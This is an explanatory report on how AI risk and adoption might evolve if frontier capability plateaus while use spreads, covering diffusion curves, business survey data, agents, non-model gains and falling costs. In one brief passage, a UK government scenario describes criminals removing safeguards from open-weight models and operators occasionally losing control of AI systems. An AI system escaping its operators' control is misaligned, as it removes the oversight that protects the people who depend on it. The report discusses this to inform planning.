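# Safety risks and oversight if AI capability stands still while its use spreads for a decade

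## What does it mean for AI to stand still while its use spreads?

In an artificial intelligence (AI) plateau with continuing diffusion, the most capable systems stop improving much while firms, governments and households keep adopting the systems that already exist. AI's capabilities and the amount of work people hand over to it have grown together since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Holding capability constant makes it easier to tell which dangers come from better systems and which come from wider use of the same ones.

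People can study a plateau without thinking it likely. Defence planners already prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends that governments treat possible AI futures the same way.

Frontier capability means what the most capable AI models can do, whoever owns them. A plateau is a period in which frontier capability stays roughly constant. Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, along with the changes in work, organisation and law that go with it. A hospital adopts an AI note-taker when it signs the contract, but diffusion is still under way years later, while the hospital rewrites its rules on who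 checks the notes and courts work out who pays when a wrong note harms a patient.

Ten years is a useful length for the scenario because it gives firms time to rebuild their procedures and legislatures time to pass laws. AI products would still change during a plateau in frontier capability. Developers could improve them by adding tools, cutting prices and connecting old models to private data.

### Four stages and their speeds

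*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is a widely read account of why capability and use move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. Their phrase "normal technology" has misled some readers. By "normal" they mean that AI will reach society by the same slow route as earlier general-purpose technologies.

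They adapt an older theory of how innovations spread and divide that route into four stages. In invention, researchers develop new methods, such as the large language model, a program that learns to produce language from enormous amounts of text. In innovation, companies turn methods into products. The last two stages are adoption and diffusion.

Invention can go very quickly where a machine can check its own work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the framework in the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that needed three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human in history. When the commentary appeared, Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for twenty years and were still not available on freeways or in snow. Engineers have to test the cars slowly because a mistake on the road, unlike a lost game of chess, can kill someone.

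Innovation faces the same obstacle. Another is that much of the knowledge needed to make a product work is a trade secret or has never been written down. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

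Adoption is slow because it depends on habit. ChatGPT's "thinking" models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Diffusion is even slower because many people have to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay has become obvious. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power.

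In a plateau, invention stops but innovation, adoption and diffusion continue. Companies would keep building products with existing methods. Normally, researchers also use lessons from how people use AI to build the next model. With frozen models, those lessons would go into products, procedures and rules.

### The shape of diffusion

Diffusion tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve:

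u(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here u(t) is the share, from 0 to 1, of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t. The midpoint t₀ is the date when half of them have adopted it, and the rate r sets how steeply u(t) rises.

The growth equation, du/dt = r·u·(1 − u), produces an S shape because the number of new users depends on both the share of people who already use the technology (u), from whom newcomers learn, and the share who have yet to start (1 − u). Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again when few people are left to persuade. It peaks at the midpoint, at a rate of r/4, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r years.

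In a hypothetical case, some use of AI stands at 10% when the models stop improving and reaches 90% ten years later, with capability unchanged. If the spread follows a logistic curve, its growth rate r is about 0.44 per year. Use passes 25% after two and a half years, 50% after five and 75% after seven and a half, and in the middle of the decade it grows by about eleven percentage points a year.

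The formula is hard to apply because it requires knowing the ceiling. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, declines to fit a logistic curve to the growth of capability in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input.) The early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the early data lead to enormously different estimates of the ceiling. Estimating a ceiling for AI use from early figures has the same problem.

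Adoption also varies too much between uses for a single curve to describe it. The share of people who have tried a chatbot can be near its maximum while the share of firms that let an agent pay their invoices is still close to zero.

### Two official pictures of a slowdown

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the stricter picture. It is a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and does not represent the OECD's official view. It describes four paths and calls the lowest "Progress Stalls". On this path, frontier capability levels off soon after 2025. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with smoother interfaces and more applications around them. People still have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the output for invented facts.

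Their historical comparison is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing for decades afterwards, so the comparison suits a plateau in capability during which use keeps spreading.

Hobbs and colleagues also define the standstill numerically. They took the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate when they wrote, doubled it, and held it fixed. Measured by how long a human expert would take, the resulting task length is about four hours for software, a day for scientific questions and three hours for hard mathematics, but only three or four minutes for operating a computer or completing a task on a website. AI at that level could write an afternoon's worth of code but would often fail at a five-minute online booking. The doubling is a convention used to make the scenario concrete, and the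 underlying evidence stops in October 2025.

"Four hours at 50%" means that an AI agent has a predicted success rate of 50% on software tasks that take human experts four hours. To get such a figure, METR estimates how long experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which its predicted success rate falls to one half. This length, called the 50% time horizon, measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

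A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human experts started the tasks without background on the project, as new hires would, so someone who already knew the project would need less time.

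The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes two futures in which AI progress is slow, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
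| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

A capability score of 1 is well above the OECD's standstill. In both futures, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Even at an adoption score of 1, people and businesses use AI regularly but tightly limit what it may do alone.

Distribution is how widely the best AI is available. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have almost caught up with closed models, whose parameters companies keep private. Businesses run open-weight models cheaply and often give them broad access. Criminals and hostile states also run them and can remove their safeguards. Attackers generally outpace defenders, AI systems carry out cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system completely.

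In Slow Burn, people grant AI less access and less autonomy, and defenders use it to find and fix flaws in software. Attacks are common, but defence generally keeps pace. Even so, fake media erode trust in elections, and many young people come to depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy.

Two societies with equally capable AI can suffer very different amounts of harm, depending on who has access to it, what people let it do and how well defenders use it. The UK scenarios illustrate this but cannot prove it, because officials chose the security scores themselves. Open Frontier also has wider access, heavier use and a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of computing power, so comparing the scenarios cannot show which of these causes the harm.

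The Government Office for Science assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and it leaves out any UK government response so that departments can test their own policies against them. Much of that response would be adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion without restricting the capability.

### The level at which AI would freeze

As of December 2026, frontier progress has not stopped, and a plateau that began now would leave AI far above the four-hour horizon in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario. The frontier had passed that level before the OECD paper came out in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues record that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, up from about four minutes in March 2024. In May 2026, METR added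 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that describes the data as of October 2026, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and METR's record lacks the newer frontier models. If that pace held from February to December, the horizon would now be near 60 hours, though this is a calculation, not a measurement.

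### What sets the pace of the effects?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from their four stages that AI's benefits and harms arise when someone deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it. They argue that users, firms and regulators therefore have many chances to shape the outcome, and that the speed of invention matters less than most commentators think. Their case for slow effects does not depend on models ceasing to improve. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the "normal technology" view surged, they told their new readers that a disappointing model was no reason to agree with them.

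*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) restated the position with a chart that places people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Kapoor and his colleagues write that many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but overlook the bottlenecks. Defenders of existing professions and institutions, they write, understand the bottlenecks well and treat them as a reason to keep things as they are.

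Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also consider what could delay the benefits. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how testing could go faster. They call resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their essay is partly a manifesto for STABL, the new research organisation it announces.

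In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. A plateau rules out that discontinuity for as long as it lasts, so the framework should hold best during one. The framework's slightly odd prediction is that, if organisations set the pace, a halt in model progress would barely alter the first few years, because firms would still be absorbing models released before the halt.

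The main reply is that AI may spread faster than electricity or the computer did. Sarma and colleagues point out that cloud services can deliver software almost instantly, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. *Lab vs. Life* adds that AI may adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier machines forced employers to restructure jobs around them. It also suggests that nimble firms, or firms that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, may outcompete cautious ones.

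Narayanan and Kapoor respond that "deployment is not diffusion". They say the two-month record counts curious people who tried a much-discussed product, and that a year later ChatGPT had only grown from 100 million users to 200 million. Later figures weaken that example. The Government Office for Science puts ChatGPT at roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and around 800 million by late 2025.

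The distinction still holds, because a person can open a chatbot every week without changing how they work. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

Some of the replies weaken once the models stop improving. How much AI could help with its own deployment depends on how capable it is when the freeze begins, so this argument is stronger at 60 hours than at four. The argument from competition requires only time, not new capability, and a decade is long enough.

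Some harms also hardly depend on diffusion. One skilled attacker with one copy of a model can do damage even where almost nobody uses AI at work. This is a gap in the view that the speed of invention matters little. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to tie security measures to capability, while labour policy can wait for visible economic change.

For the harms that depend on wide use, the disagreement is about the size of r. Suppose again that some use of AI stands at 10% when the plateau begins. If the climb from 10% to 90% takes thirty years, similar to the lag after electrification, only about a third of eventual users will have adopted it by the end of the decade. If the climb takes five years, use reaches 90% halfway through the decade, and people spend the remaining years with a technology that is almost everywhere and no longer changing much.

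## How far has AI spread through business, and how much is left?

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. They can all be right, because researchers count different businesses and define "use" differently. The estimates agree much more closely on how fast use is growing, which is the rate r in the logistic curve. Most of the businesses counted as users have changed little about how they work.

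### The main measures

The best source on American firms as a whole is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms from a sample of 1.2 million, reaching each firm once every twelve weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of firms with employees used AI in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1. The table's figure for mid-April, 19.8%, matches the national rate in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

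Large firms are well ahead in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% for firms with five to nine, and 23.3% for firms with one to four.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, looks at payments instead. Its lead economist reports that 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Payment data can understate AI use because they miss free tools and AI features inside other software (St. Louis Fed, 2026, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*). They can also overstate it, since a firm can pay for a subscription its staff rarely open (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

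Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly report on AI, compares Ramp's September figure of 55.9% with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. More than a third of the respondents work for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, where a single marketing team using a chatbot is enough for a respondent to answer yes.

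*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted with central banks, of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms use AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

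*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports on two American surveys from November 2025. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, though only 12% used it daily. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms that employ 78% of the labour force had adopted AI.

| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
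| Census survey | Late October 2026 | US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Census survey, 250 or more staff | Six surveys to early October 2026 | The same, large firms only | 40.7% |
| Ramp | October 2026 | Businesses on Ramp that paid for AI that month | 56.8% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |
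| Survey of individuals | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey | November 2025 | US labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is how each survey treats firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26. This is still far below 78%, so firm size cannot explain the whole gap.

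Some of the remaining difference between the surveys probably comes from who answers them. About one in ten Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives are better placed to know, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Combined surveys of workers and firms in the United States and Europe found large gaps in AI use between the two, according to the review of studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). The researchers who ran the surveys traced part of the gap to management practices and to the mix of firms and workers. A European Commission briefing of October 2026, as relayed by The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, puts use in Europe at roughly three in ten workers and three in ten enterprises, which looks similar to the American figures.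 The combined surveys are the better guide to how the two compare, since the Commission and the Census Bureau ask different questions.

### Two changes to the Census question

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025, the Bureau started asking whether a firm had used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to between 17% and 18%.

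The old wording had confused people. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services, while others first answered no and then told interviewers that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. By Allen's figures, the new question raised measured use by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. The change also meant that new results could not be compared directly with earlier ones, and a Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed it for that reason.

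The second change came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Since October 19 the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

Willison reproduces both questions, which also differ in their examples. The old question listed technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one lists everyday uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service. An unfamiliar term could lead some firms to answer no, while the everyday examples could lead others to answer yes. The first result under the new wording was 24.2%, down from 24.6%, and the next was 25.0%. The share had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys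 in early 2026 with no change of wording, so a small effect from the new wording, in either direction, would be indistinguishable from noise.

### Most firms use AI for a few things

A firm that answers yes to the Census question may have rebuilt its customer service around AI or drafted one advertisement with a chatbot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell such cases apart using extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 firms answered, but the response rate was only about 10%, so the firms that replied may differ from those that did not.

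The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing were the most common at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were near the bottom. AI has therefore spread first through office work, where a person can usually read the output before it has any effect.

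The pattern is similar for individual tasks. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported that workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some employees evidently start using AI before their employer does, or without telling anyone.

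Among firms using AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, meaning a person still did the task with AI's help. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated how deeply America's largest listed companies use AI. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score the passages about AI in each company's annual filing, where materially false statements are illegal, from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Technology companies made up two thirds of the firms that scored 4 or 5. Filings are an imprecise measure, since a company may leave out uses that investors would not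 care about, but they suggest that about four in five of these companies had not got past exploration and limited applications.

Spending is even more lopsided. Kharazian finds that the median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of firms is $10,200. About 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp comes from that top 1%, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

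Firms that already use AI are using it more, though. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The amount of text the product generated, measured in tokens (chunks of a few characters), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew nearly fourfold, so existing customers accounted for about half of the total growth. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and tokens are an imperfect measure, because a model that writes longer answers produces more of them without doing more work. Even so, one would expect growth on this scale among existing customers if adoption were only the start of diffusion.

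### Agents still keep office hours

Agents matter more for safety than chatbots because they can act before a person has looked at the result. The newest evidence on how firms use agents comes from how their AI use varies across the week. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread a firm's AI use evenly over the week, so Sunday would have one seventh of the total, or about 14%. On Ramp, Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

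Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that employees start this use than that they supervise it, because an agent that someone launches in the morning and leaves alone until the afternoon looks the same in the token counts as a chatbot that someone talks to all day. An AI customer service agent may also be less active on Sundays because fewer customers contact it, not because employees are away.

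Customer success and support teams accounted for 13.3% of Ramp's classified AI spending in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian suspects that service chatbots explain the rise. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-agentic use still produced the overwhelming majority of ChatGPT Enterprise tokens up to March 2026. Agents are therefore at an early stage in most firms, and much of their spread would still be to come if AI capability plateaued now.

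### When would nine firms in ten use AI?

A logistic curve can quickly turn these figures into a date. The log-odds of a share u are ln(u / (1 − u)), the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. If use follows a logistic curve that ends at 100%, the log-odds rise by the same amount, r, every year, so two observations are enough to estimate r.

In the Census survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 322 days. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.44, from −1.56 to −1.12, or about 0.50 a year. A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 3.32 higher than the latest figure. At 0.50 a year, that rise would take about six and a half years, and 90% of firms would be using AI by the spring of 2033.

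The same calculation works for other series.

| Series | Earlier share | Later share | Rise in log-odds per year | 90% reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, current question | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 0.50 | 2033 |
| Census, old question | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (October 2025) | 0.51 | 2034 |
| Ramp, paying businesses | 46.6% (December 2025) | 56.8% (October 2026) | 0.49 | 2030 |
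| US workers, generative AI at work | 31.0% (November 2024) | 40.7% (November 2025) | 0.42 | 2031 |
| S&P 500 firms scoring 4 or 5 | 5% (2022) | 21% (2025) | 0.54 | 2032 |

The rates are surprisingly close, given how differently the researchers define use. The dates are four years apart mainly because the series start from different levels. Some of the agreement may be luck, but it makes a rate near 0.5 more believable than the Census figures alone do. That rate is slightly faster than the 0.44 needed to take a technology from 10% to 90% in a decade.

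The projected date for reaching 90% depends heavily on the survey's wording, and even more on the endpoints used to estimate growth. The change of wording in November 2025 raised the Census figure from about 10% to 17.3%, which equals about fifteen months of growth at the projected rate. The log-odds rose by 0.32 a year between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, and by 0.71 a year from then until early October. Adoption would take more than ten years to reach 90% at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

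The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only half ever do, the same two Census figures fit a curve that is already at its midpoint, reaches 45% of firms by early 2030 and never gets near 90%.

Some evidence suggests a ceiling below 100%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 69% to only 75% over three years. That is a rise of 0.1 a year in log-odds, a fifth of the rate in the table. Such short-range forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. American firms' answers to the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 implied that about 22% would be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were at the end of June.

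Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* compares generative AI with the personal computer, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Each of those had reached 40% to 50% of workers about a decade after its first mass-market product, and then its spread slowed sharply. Generative AI reached 41% in three years. If the slowdown comes at a certain share of workers, because the remaining jobs have little use for the technology, generative AI could be close to it. If it comes after a certain number of years, generative AI could reach a much larger share of workers first.

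Every rate in the table comes from a period when models were improving quickly, and some firms surely adopted AI because a new model could do something the old one could not. Nobody has measured r without such improvements, so these rates may not apply to a plateau.

Even if adoption reached 90% on schedule, that would only mean that nearly every firm had used AI for something in the past fortnight. The S&P 500 row tracks use in production, but technology companies supply most of its growth, and their rate is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a builder will follow. Arnon's estimate of how much work firms will eventually automate is much lower. He estimates that AI could do tasks that account for about 40% of American labour income, but that firms will find only 23% of those tasks worth automating, which leaves just under a tenth of the economy. The 23% comes from research on computer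 vision, where Yu and colleagues note that the economics look poor mostly when a firm has to build its own model. Firms can rent a language model by the token, so the true share could well be higher.

### What slows deep use

Reliability is the most obvious obstacle. A worker who asks a chatbot for a draft can fix the mistakes, but a firm that hands over a whole process needs every step to work. If AI gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent and go unchecked, the whole process succeeds only about two-thirds of the time. Yu and colleagues argue that many firms are waiting for general-purpose models to become accurate enough, because building their own would cost too much. If capability stood still, those firms would wait in vain unless better tools or checks around the model made the results accurate enough.

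Firms take on more liability as they check less of an AI's work. A firm that lets an agent approve refunds or order parts has to answer for the agent's mistakes, and so may the firms it trades with. Yu and colleagues call this a network risk, since suppliers and customers depend on each other's output being correct. They cite theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which gradual adoption is the best response to a technology that might cause a disaster. Each year without a mishap makes the next group of firms more willing to adopt, so use starts slowly and then accelerates.

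Deep use also requires data in a form that AI can access, which many firms do not have. *From the firm- to the application-level* summarises a study of French firms, which found that firms were more likely to adopt AI for the first time in 2020 if they had data security systems, staff training in information technology and customer data from their websites. The study predates ChatGPT. A chatbot can write an email without any of these things, but an agent that handles orders needs the customer's records and permission to use them.

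The slowest part is probably reorganisation. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a Census working paper on manufacturers between 2017 and 2021, found that AI lowered productivity and profits at first and raised performance only later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In the short run, the factories held more half-finished goods and bought more robots. Yu and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery in the profit margins of S&P 500 firms as they moved towards deep use, though they don't claim that AI caused it. A manager who reorganises around AI has to defend worse results for a while, which may be why so many firms go no further than chatbots.

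A halt in model progress would ease some of these obstacles more than others. The models themselves would stay about as reliable as they were, though firms would have years to learn where they fail. Reorganising could become easier, because a firm that rebuilt its procedures around a model would not have to do it again when a better one came out six months later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, adoption should be slower when the technology is growing faster, so a halt would also weaken one argument for caution. Firms that had held back because AI was changing too quickly would have less reason to wait.

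## What keeps changing when the best model does not?

If a firm adopted AI during a plateau, the product would still change from year to year as the supplier improved what surrounds the model and cut the price. Open-weight models would also get closer to the best models.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call improvements that come from outside the base model "non-model gains". They worry about safety rules that rely on testing a model before its release. Such rules assume that training determines what a model can do, but later gains can make the test results out of date.

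### Gains from outside the model

Inference gain comes from using more computing power each time a model runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Qwen model, with four billion parameters, performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by repeatedly merging its own candidate answers. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. Google's Gemini 3 is generally better, but DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

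Earlier language models gave only slightly better answers when they had more time to think. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, made the extra time much more useful. The gains from extra thinking time during a plateau would therefore depend partly on how well the last generation of models had learned to use that time.

Systems gain comes from what engineers build around a model, such as tools, detailed prompts, and scaffolds, which are programs that organise the work of one or more copies of the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, though one discovery doesn't show how much the tools added. Scaffolds also spread easily because others can copy a published design,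 whereas a company can keep a trained model to itself.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer did not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. Because these assets are secret, outsiders can hardly estimate the gain. As an indication, Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as using a thousand times more computing for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. A gain that large is probably confined to the subject the data covers. Private business records could bring smaller gains for years, because many firms have not yet put their data in a form that AI can use.

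Goemans and colleagues expect other gains to matter more in future, but give no measurements of them. One is embodiment, in which a model controls a robot through sensors and motors. An invented fact that misleads someone in a chat could injure them if a robot acted on it.

Another is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as people use it. Today's models mostly stay fixed after release because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. Continual learning doesn't fit neatly with the assumption of a plateau, since a model that keeps learning also keeps changing. If it made the best models much more capable, the plateau would end.

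Diffusion effects arise when large numbers of AI systems interact, or when many organisations rely on the same model and share its flaws. Testing a single model cannot reveal these effects. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

### How far can a fixed model go?

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the base model still limits what tools and extra computing can achieve. Big Sleep and many other famous demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The researchers reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available systems improve, even if the upper limit stays at the frontier. That is a good reason to keep watching non-model gains, but the researchers also concede much of the objection by making this argument. During a plateau, these gains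 may do more to help people reach the frontier than to advance it.

Extra attempts help only with tasks that a model sometimes gets right. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a smaller gain. The model always failed on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so more attempts would raise its success rate on tasks of that length to roughly two thirds at most, and only if a person or program could identify the successful attempts.

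Longer reasoning has diminishing returns too. In *The Price of Progress*, a study of what it costs to run AI models on benchmarks, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) note that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computing used, until they approach the top of the scale. If ten times the computing adds five points, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount.

Higher spending accounts for more of the rise in test scores in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores rose only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test fixed. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on their mathematics and software benchmarks.

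Most users have not been able to afford to run AI models at their most expensive settings. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. As prices fell during a plateau, ordinary users could afford settings like that, and AI would seem to them to be improving even though the best result available at any price had stayed the same.

According to Goemans and colleagues, basic tools add less as models become more competent, while complex systems of agents can add more when the model inside them is better. If models stopped improving, these systems would no longer gain from better models, and engineers would have to improve the design of the systems themselves.

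In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Nobody knows how much of that gap better tools could close without a better model.

### The falling price of the same ability

Price is the easiest of these changes to measure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a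 question. That is a 725-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

If the price falls 13-fold each year, a task that costs $100 today would cost $7.69 after one year, 59 cents after two and about 4.5 cents after three. A hobbyist could then run hundreds of times a task that only a large company would pay to run even once today.

These are prices for reaching a benchmark score, and the cost of finished work may fall more slowly. One reader commented under Roodman and Bye's essay that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who signs off. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies are making losses, so their investors may be subsidizing part of the price drop.

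Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated that hardware costs for a given performance fell about 30% a year, while better algorithms and training cut prices about threefold a year. They attribute the rest to competition, whose effect they estimated by comparing price trends for all models with those for open-weight models. Any company can run an open-weight model for customers, so its price should stay close to the cost of the computing. By this comparison, competition cut prices by a factor of about 1.2 a year on the science test and 2.5 on the mathematics test.

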